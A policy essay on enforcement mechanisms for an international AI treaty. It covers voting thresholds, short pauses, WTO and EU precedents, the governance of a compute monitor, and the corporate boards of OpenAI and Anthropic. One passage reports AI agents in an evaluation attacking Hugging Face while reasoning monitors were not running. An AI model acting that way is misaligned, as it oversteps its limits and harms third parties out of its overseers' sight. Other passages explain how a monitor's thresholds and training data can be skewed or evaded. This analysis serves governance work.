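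A government that lost could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges and needed three to hear a case. The members still appointed judges by ordinary consensus, so any member could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority and missed the 90-day deadline for appeals. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration began blocking all appointments in 2017. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms, so the body could no longer hear new appeals. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. By mid-2025 a group of 130 members had proposed more than 80 times to fill the seats.

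This gave losing governments a way to escape rulings. The WTO can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and the appeals body has no judges to decide appeals. In November 2022, for example, a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed the next month, which stopped the WTO from adopting the ruling. The United States did the same after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

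The reversed vote still works, but the drafters kept the old consensus rule for appointing judges. They could have removed the incentive to block appointments by making rulings final whenever nobody was available to hear an appeal. That would have been hard on a government with good grounds for appeal, though probably less damaging than letting every losing government escape its ruling. In 2020, the EU, China and several other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the arrangement binds only those who join.

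### Deficit fines that the Commission did not propose

EU governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national income. In 2003 France and Germany broke the limit, and the other finance ministers let them off. A 2011 law made it harder to let off countries that use the euro. If the European Commission recommends a fine, it takes effect unless a qualified majority of the euro governments, excluding the accused, rejects it within ten days.

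In July 2016 the EU's finance ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits. The year before, these had been about 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP. The European Commission could have recommended fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain, but the law let it recommend less in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. On 27 July it recommended fines of zero, and the ministers accepted.

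The reversed vote makes the Commission's recommendation hard to overturn, even when it is lenient. Governments that wanted to fine Spain would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommended fine of zero. The power to prevent a fine had largely passed from the ministers to the Commission, which was also open to political pressure. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually a strict enforcer, reportedly lobbied commissioners to spare Spain.

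The Commission may still have been right. About a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed, and a fine would have increased the deficit it was meant to punish. But a penalty that looks unreasonable whenever it could be imposed will deter few governments. The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit. In 2015, however, ministers used an ordinary vote to fine Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported health spending. That fine was much smaller and the offence clearer, which probably mattered more than the voting rule. In 2024 the EU changed the maximum deficit fine to 0.05% of national income every six months, partly to make the threat more credible.

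### What happens when someone refuses to act

E does not have to win a vote if it or an ally can block another step. In these cases, states disputed who could trigger the procedure, blocked appointments, let a mandate expire and ignored the result. They could also withhold money. The five states should therefore decide in advance what happens if someone refuses to do their part at any step. They could adopt defaults like these:

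| Refusal | Default |
|---|---|
| A state will not call a vote | Any other state can call it |
| The president will not schedule the vote | Voting opens automatically within a day |
| A state does not vote | Voting closes on time without it |
| The states cannot agree on a new analyst | Staff draw one by lot from an approved list |
| The states cannot agree on a budget | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for the number of sites |
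| A state does not recognise the result | The chips obey any order with enough valid signatures |

The last default is the main advantage that AI enforcement could have over sanctions. Sanctions on Iran work only if other countries stop trading with it, so Russia and China can weaken them by continuing to trade. Chips that check signatures would stop whether or not D recognised the order, provided that E had let technicians install and maintain the controls.

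Defaults can also make states less willing to compromise. Security Council Report suggests allocating committee chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot, but notes that some members would object to losing their choice. It also reports that some members did not want the temporary arrangements to work too well, because that would reduce the pressure for a deal. Keeping up that pressure is reasonable when the work can wait, but the monitor needs analysts throughout a thirty-day run.

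### A short pause that needs more votes to continue

A reversed vote on a long pause would give too much power to whoever could start one. If two states could start a pause and it continued until three of A, B, C and D voted to end it, A and B could keep E's site closed forever. A pause that expires unless more states confirm it avoids this. The states could set these thresholds, with only A, B, C and D voting:

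| Act | Approvals needed | When it ends | Approved: real breach | Approved: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 2 of 4 | After 7 days | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Extended pause | 3 of 4, after inspectors report | After 30 days, unless renewed | 99.8% | 0.003% |
| Destroying chips or deleting the model | 4 of 4, after inspectors report | Never | 92% | Under 0.001% |

The first row assumes, as before, that each state judges the evidence correctly 90% of the time. The other rows assume that an inspection raises this to 98% and that the states still err independently. Each percentage applies only to cases that reach that vote.

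Together, the first two votes lead to an extended pause in 99.4% of real breaches and about two in a million false alarms. A single 3-of-4 vote on the original evidence would lead to a stop in 94.8% of real breaches and 0.4% of false alarms. The two-stage rule does better on both measures, but it causes more short interruptions. If 950 of 1,000 alarms are false, about 50 innocent sites would be paused for a week. Letting any one state start a pause would raise that to about 330.

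On day 10, A asks for a pause and B and C approve. E's chips stop with 20 days of work left, so delay no longer helps E during the pause. Inspectors enter on day 11 and report on day 13, and the states have until day 17 to decide on an extension. If they don't extend the pause, the run restarts and finishes on day 37 instead of day 30.

The pause must be long enough for the governments to answer. If willing governments take three days on average to approve an extension, the chance of getting three of the four approvals within a week is 95%. If they take ten days on average, the chance is only 32%, and most justified pauses would expire before enough governments had approved an extension. The governments have even less time if the count starts from the inspectors' report on day 13. Ministers could name deputies with authority to vote, or the states could make the first pause longer.

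A single deadline extension might also be sensible if E delays the inspectors. Without one, E could keep them out for seven days and then restart its chips. Each day that E denies access could add a day to the pause, so that E gains nothing by delaying.

Permanent acts require unanimity because engineers can restart paused chips but can't restore a destroyed cluster or a model with no other copy. This lets D block a permanent penalty against E, which is tolerable because the other three can keep renewing the pause. But letting E finish the run is also irreversible if E can then copy the model elsewhere. The inspectors should therefore stay at the site after a short pause ends, in case they find something that justifies another vote.

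### Excluding the accused and the accuser

Under a fixed threshold, excluding E from the vote makes little difference, because E would vote against pausing its own site. Exclusion matters more when a decision needs unanimity, when the threshold is a share of the voters, or when a reversed vote counts objections, because E's vote then makes enforcement harder.

Excluding a state from the vote also doesn't stop its allies from blocking action. Iran had no seat on the Security Council in 2025 and 2026, but Russia and China blocked the experts on its behalf. If the states excluded allies as well, they would have to decide who counts as one, and A could claim that any state likely to vote no was too close to E. It seems safer to exclude only the state whose site is at issue and set thresholds that the others can reach without D. If the run uses data centres in both D and E, neither should vote.

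A could still misuse exclusion by accusing several states at once. If an accused state lost its vote in every case, A could accuse C and D of unrelated breaches shortly before the vote on E. Each state should therefore lose its vote only in its own case.

There is also a good argument for excluding the accuser from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. If A votes to pause E's site whatever the evidence, a short pause needs only one more approval, and the chance of a wrongful pause rises from 5.2% to 27%. If A may request the pause but two of B, C and D must approve it, the chance falls to 2.8%, and the states still stop 97% of real breaches.

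This works less well if D always protects E, because B and C must then both approve, and they would do so in only 81% of real breaches. But A can still demand an inspection without a vote and come back with better evidence. A could also vote on extending the pause, since the others would have the inspectors' report by then and A would be less able to mislead them. Even if A always voted yes then, an innocent site would face a longer pause only if two of the other three misread the report.

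### Repeated pauses as harassment

A could abuse even a seven-day pause by asking for a new one whenever the last expired. Banning a second pause at the same site for a month would prevent back-to-back pauses, but E's run has only 20 days left, so E could be certain of finishing it after one unsuccessful pause.

A limit on requests would be safer. Each state might be allowed two a year against the same country, not counting any pause that the others later extend. A could then pause E's sites for at most 14 days a year, and only if two other states approved both times. If all four states used both requests, the total would be 56 days, or 15% of the year. That would be a serious loss, but four states that agree so often to act against E could probably also agree to extend a pause.

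E could try to make A waste its requests by running lawful work that looked suspicious, then start the forbidden run when A had none left. To prevent this, the states could return a request to A if E failed to declare the work or refused to explain it. After an honest mistake, A would still lose the request.

The states could also compensate the owners of innocent sites. If a site has 100,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, a week's pause costs about $34 million. Making A pay would discourage careless accusations, but also justified ones from poorer states. The states could avoid that problem by paying from a shared fund and charging A only if it had concealed or invented evidence. The fund wouldn't fully repair the harm, because a competitor might use the week to release its model first.

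### Powerful states that leave

A state that can't veto a decision may leave the agreement or disable it. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and it made WTO appeals impossible while remaining a member. Iranian officials warned in 2025 that the snapback could lead Iran to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If E has some of the world's largest data centres, its departure would do more damage than a wrongful vote in its favour.

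This is the best argument for giving E a veto, and procedural rules can't fully answer it, but they can make staying easier to accept. E would have to accept occasional short pauses, with a limit on requests and a right to compensation, but not unlimited control of its industry by its rivals. Destroying chips or deleting a model would need every other state's approval, including D's. Expiring chip licences could also make leaving less attractive.

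A permanent veto might keep E in the agreement on paper without restraining it. The others would gain some information and perhaps some goodwill, but they would have no reliable way to stop a dangerous run. If E will join only with a veto, the others might accept one over permanent penalties but not over inspections and short pauses. This would protect E from the worst abuses, and if E refused even a one-week pause, the others would learn something about its intentions.

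### The threat of acting alone

Some states might enforce the rules on their own when a vote fails, as the draft treaty's Protective Actions would allow. Supporters argue that this threat discourages council members from blocking action. If E expects sabotage or an air strike after vetoing an inspection, it may prefer to admit the inspectors.

The history of the WTO gives this argument some support. In the 1980s the United States judged other countries' trade practices under its own law and threatened tariffs against countries whose practices it considered unfair. Other governments accepted automatic rulings partly to restrain the United States, and the WTO's rules require members to bring complaints to it before retaliating. The threat of acting alone helped create a stronger system, although the United States later disabled part of it.

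However, the threat may have the least influence on guilty states. Suppose E would lose secrets worth 1 unit in an inspection and 50 units in an attack. If E is innocent, it should admit inspectors when the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. If E is guilty and would also lose a training run worth 29 units in the inspection, it should admit them only when the chance exceeds 60%. The threat would still help the others identify cheating, because innocent states would refuse less often.

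Critics object that a vote means little if A will attack whatever the result. The other states may then approve a pause they think is unjustified to prevent an attack, so A in effect controls their votes. Events in Iran support this concern. Israel attacked the day after the IAEA's board voted, before the Security Council had dealt with the finding, and the fighting led Iran to shut out the inspectors. The return of sanctions in September 2025 didn't prevent another war five months later. Iran negotiated as the snapback deadline approached, but its concessions were too late and too vague to change the outcome.

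The threat is more useful if it depends on how the council fails. A has some reason to act alone when E prevents a vote, but a much weaker case when the states have examined the evidence and rejected a pause. The states could agree that anyone who attacks after losing a vote forfeits the draft treaty's protection against retaliation, and that only reversible steps, such as suspending chip sales, are allowed during a deadlock.

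A might then stay away from a vote it expected to lose and claim the council was deadlocked. If the vote had a fixed closing time and no minimum attendance, A's absence would not prevent a result. A could still ignore a rejection and attack E, but the other states would be free to retaliate.

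## Boards that govern the monitor

The states can vote only on cases that reach them. Most cases start with an alarm from the monitor, so whoever decides what the monitor looks for can steer enforcement without voting on any case.

### How settings decide cases

Suppose A's engineers write a detection rule that flags any site drawing more than 30 megawatts for ten straight days. The rule is worded the same for every country, but E's companies train each model at one large site, while A's companies spread the work over several sites that each stay below 30 megawatts. As a result, the monitor flags 90% of the breaches in E and 20% of those in A. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if the accused state always refuses, the other four stop 94.8% of flagged breaches. They therefore stop 85% of E's breaches and 19% of A's, even though they apply the same standard to both.

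A could also use the monitor's settings to harass E, even without a vote on its own accusations. If any two of B, C and D can approve a short pause, they approve 2.8% of false alarms. That is about one wrongful pause a year if E's sites produce 40 false alarms a year, and about eleven if A's engineers make the monitor sensitive enough to produce 400.

This kind of bias is hard to spot from the voting record, which covers only the sites that the monitor flagged. To find it, E would need data on the sites in A that the monitor never flagged.

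### Six standing decisions

The five states would have to make at least six kinds of decision about the monitor, mostly before any particular case arose. They could divide them like this, with all five states voting:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model and its updates | The monitor's engineers | Four of five states | Any state, by running the old and new versions on past cases |
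| Detection thresholds | Technical staff | Four of five states | Any state, by applying the new threshold to last year's records |
| Access to raw evidence | Any state's cleared analysts | Nobody, but withholding a record takes four of five | The host state, from a log of who read what |
| Senior staff | The head of the monitor | Three of five states | Any state, from published nationalities and past employers |
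| Budget | The head of the monitor | Three of five states | Outside accountants |
| Audits | Any state | Nobody | All five states, which receive the full results |

Updates need particular care because retraining a model can change its behaviour in undocumented ways. Requiring two people to approve each change would stop a rogue engineer, but not a state whose engineers write most of the updates. Before each vote, the engineers should list, for each country, which alarms the new version would have added or dropped in the past. The monitor's computers could then reject any version without four signatures, just as chips would check the signatures on rule updates.

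Under a 4-of-5 rule, E and one ally can block a new threshold, which leaves the old one in force. That would suit E, because a fixed threshold catches less each year. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every year, then after three years the threshold lets through models that would once have needed eight times as much computing. The states could instead agree at the start that the threshold will fall on a schedule unless four of them vote to hold it.

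Proposals set very different compute thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects the figure to rise so that it covers only a few systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A monitor using the 10²⁶ threshold would not apply extra scrutiny to runs almost a hundred times larger than the treaty allows.

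Staffing can matter as much as voting. If state A supplies 30 of the monitor's 40 engineers because it has the most experts, its engineers will write most of the proposals, and the other states will have few people able to criticise those proposals. Limiting each state's share of the engineers would help, though the monitor might have to hire weaker engineers for a few years.

Any state should be able to order an audit without the agreement of the others, for the same reason that any operator should be able to raise an alarm. An audit harms nobody unless it exposes secrets, and if audits required a vote, a state that had tampered with the monitor would vote against one.

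### Votes in proportion to money

The states that pay for the monitor may want votes in proportion to their contributions. Suppose state A has 40 votes, B has 30, C has 15, D has 10 and E has 5, and a decision needs 65 of the 100.

Ten combinations of states have enough votes. All ten include A, because the other four have only 60 between them. Eight consist of A and B with any selection of the rest, including none. The other two are A, C and D, with or without E. A state is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it:

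| State | Votes | Winning coalitions in which it is decisive | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| B | 30 | 6 | 30% |
| C | 15 | 2 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A can veto anything but can't pass anything alone. D has as much power as C, although C pays 50% more. E pays 5% of the cost and has no power, since no coalition needs its votes. The lawyer John Banzhaf popularized this kind of count in 1965 by showing that three of the six members of a county board in New York State could never change a result.

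Small changes to the number of votes required can matter more than changes to the shares. If a decision needs 60 votes, B, C, D and E can outvote A, so A loses its veto and E is decisive in two coalitions. If it needs 70, A, C and D can no longer win without E. E should therefore bargain over the number of votes required before bargaining for another vote or two.

The count treats every coalition as equally likely, which is a poor assumption for rival states. If A and B never vote together, the only winning coalition left is A, C and D together, with or without E. C and D can then each block every decision, including any change to the monitor's settings, and would probably ask for something in return for their votes.

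### Intelsat and its proposed successors

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network, used weighted votes. The American member initially held 61% of the vote, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States could therefore block these decisions but couldn't make them alone.

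Permanent rules replaced these in 1973. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The five states could copy the second option by letting any four of them pass a decision regardless of voting weight. B, C, D and E could then overrule A on a biased detection rule.

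According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have built a satellite system by itself, but gave up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international one. The review also says that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. ITER, a fusion energy project, gives the European Union 45% of the votes and most other members about 10% each, but requires unanimity on many issues, where the weights make no difference.

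*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats Intelsat as a precedent for AI and as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tentatively proposes a design in which votes follow investment and the United States holds 52%.

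One aim of that design is to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, but the voting weights alone would not do this. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that needed a simple majority, and the other members' 48% would give them no more power than E's five votes. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block them but could not pass them alone. The design also divides control over the computers and the model weights, which might restrain a government that had won the vote.

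Intelsat is a better precedent for a joint project than for a body that polices its own members. Its members all wanted the satellites to work, and their voting shares were based on how much they used the network. If votes on the monitor's board were based on computing power in the same way, the states with the most to hide would have the most say over what the monitor looked for.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. This would make a monitor simpler to design, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a breach. But the consortium's own laboratory would also need monitoring, and a board that wanted the project to succeed would be a poor choice for that job. The proposal leaves the rules for enforcing the ban to later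 work.

Belfield would leave development with companies and create an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips, so the agency could penalise a state by withholding a certificate, without a separate vote on sanctions. Whoever wrote the certification standard would have great influence over which states get chips. So would the few countries that make the chips, because they could stop exporting to a certified state or keep supplying one that had lost its certificate.

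### OpenAI: a board that won the vote and lost

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

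According to OpenAI, a law firm hired by the new board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But it shows that people without a vote can reverse a decision if the organisation can't function without them. If most of the monitor's engineers came from A and would resign together, A would have similar power over the five states.

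In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose as well as profit, but the non-profit kept control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive its information. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

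The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The committee's requests for more data had also delayed other models. This is fairly good evidence that the committee has real influence, though outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why.

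The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is less encouraging. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents in the tests went on to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The decision about which work to monitor mattered more here than the committee's power to halt a release.

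It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. The memorandum entitles the non-profit to reasonable staff and resources from the company, and the non-profit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee may therefore be able to get the help it needs if it asks.

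The overlap between the two boards is also a weakness, because most of the non-profit's directors, who supervise the company, also help run it as members of its board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not sit on both. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano then joined the non-profit's board, and that he can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

### Anthropic: four seats out of seven

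Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could elect four of seven.

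The founders gained power too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no right to profits. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), this vote elects the other three directors. The public and other ordinary shareholders hold the remaining 49.9%, which can't change the result while the founders agree. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). This is a sensible default because a split among the founders passes the decision to the other shareholders instead of blocking it.

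The trust can formally outvote the founders on the board through its directors, but its influence is indirect. Popular AI notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If management decides to release one and the trustees disagree, the trustees can replace directors, but the model may be in use long before the new directors act.

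A party that fills most of a board's seats may still lack a majority of votes if one of those seats is vacant. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post from early October, loops (2026) reports that one of the four board seats filled by the trust was then empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. An ordinary vacancy was enough to remove the trust's majority, whereas governments had to block appointments to weaken the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

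Others may also be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks its members are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

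No public dispute has yet tested the trust against the founders, so its strength is unknown. If the five states set up a similar body, the main difficulty would be acting in time. They could dismiss the head of the monitor for ignoring E's site, but E's run takes only thirty days and could finish before the dismissal had any effect. A board that governs a monitor therefore needs the power to order a particular check immediately, as well as the power to choose the monitor's head.

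### Binding the monitor to the treaty

The states might try to reduce the board's discretion by making the monitor follow the treaty directly. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey the state using them except when an order would breach a chosen treaty. The article is mainly about agents that do military, economic or intelligence work for governments, but the method could apply to a monitor. If A's officials told such a monitor to skip A's data centres, it would refuse.

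This would deal well with crude abuse, provided that A couldn't retrain the monitor alone. Cases where the treaty's meaning is unclear are harder. Suppose the treaty caps the computing used to train "a single model", and E trains ten models, each just below the cap, then merges them into one. E argues that it trained ten models, while A argues that E trained one model with almost ten times the permitted computing.

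*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to settle such questions. The agents could apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the states could write special rules and set up a tribunal. Under the Convention, an interpreter reads a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning of "a single model" may favour E while the purpose favours A. An AI system could write a competent opinion for either side, and the engineers who trained it could influence which side it chose through the examples they selected. Whoever chose the training data would then control the threshold, and the other states would find the data harder to inspect than the threshold itself.

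The parties to a treaty can also agree later on what it means. But that normally takes all of them, so E could veto any interpretation that applied to its own conduct. A tribunal avoids this if the states can't block the appointment of judges and it rules within days. For example, the states could let three judges, drawn by lot from an approved list, decide whether merging models counts as training one. A short pause would be in force until they ruled.

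If the states agreed on examples beforehand, the judges would have less to do. The states could write several hundred hypothetical cases with answers, including some about merged models, and reject any version of the monitor that got them wrong. They could also change the country names in each case and check that the answers stayed the same. E's engineers would still look for methods that no example covered, so the list would need regular additions, which someone would also have to approve.

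### Comparing rival monitors

Instead of sharing a single monitor, the states could also each run their own on the same records and compare the results. The nuclear test-ban organisation already does something similar by sending data from its stations to member states, which can analyse it and reach their own conclusions.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are real and each monitor judges 90% of cases correctly, independently of the others. The results depend on how the states combine the verdicts:

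| Rule for confirming an alarm | Real breaches confirmed, out of 50 | False alarms confirmed, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 45 | 95 |
| Either of two monitors | 49.5 | 180.5 |
| Both of two monitors | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| Two of three monitors | 48.6 | 26.6 |

Two monitors would disagree about 180 of the 1,000 alarms. Nine of those 180 would be real, or 5%, the same proportion as among all 1,000. The conflicting verdicts would therefore not help identify the real alarms, and people would have to examine each case from the beginning. If each case took two analysts three days, this would take 1,080 working days. A third monitor would settle most of the disagreements by majority with far less work, though it would still make some mistakes.

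The figures assume honest monitors, and rival states have reasons to build dishonest ones. If E's monitor always clears sites in E, a rule requiring both A's and E's monitors to find a violation gives E a veto. If a finding by either monitor is enough, A decides alone. The states should therefore exclude the host's monitor, and probably the accuser's, as they would with those states' votes. The remaining monitors may still make the same mistakes if the states built them from the same commercial model.

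Using five monitors also makes E's records harder to keep secret, because it requires five copies of the records or five programs running inside E's data centre, and each gives a spy another opportunity. The states could run all five programs on sealed computers at the site and release only the verdicts and a short explanation. The full records would stay there for inspectors to examine if the verdicts differed.

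Some disagreements between monitors would be worth the expense. Because every monitor reads the same records, engineers can find the cause of a disagreement by changing one detail at a time until the two monitors agree. If A's monitor ignored a run spread over several sites and B's flagged it, this test would identify A's 30-megawatt rule as the cause.
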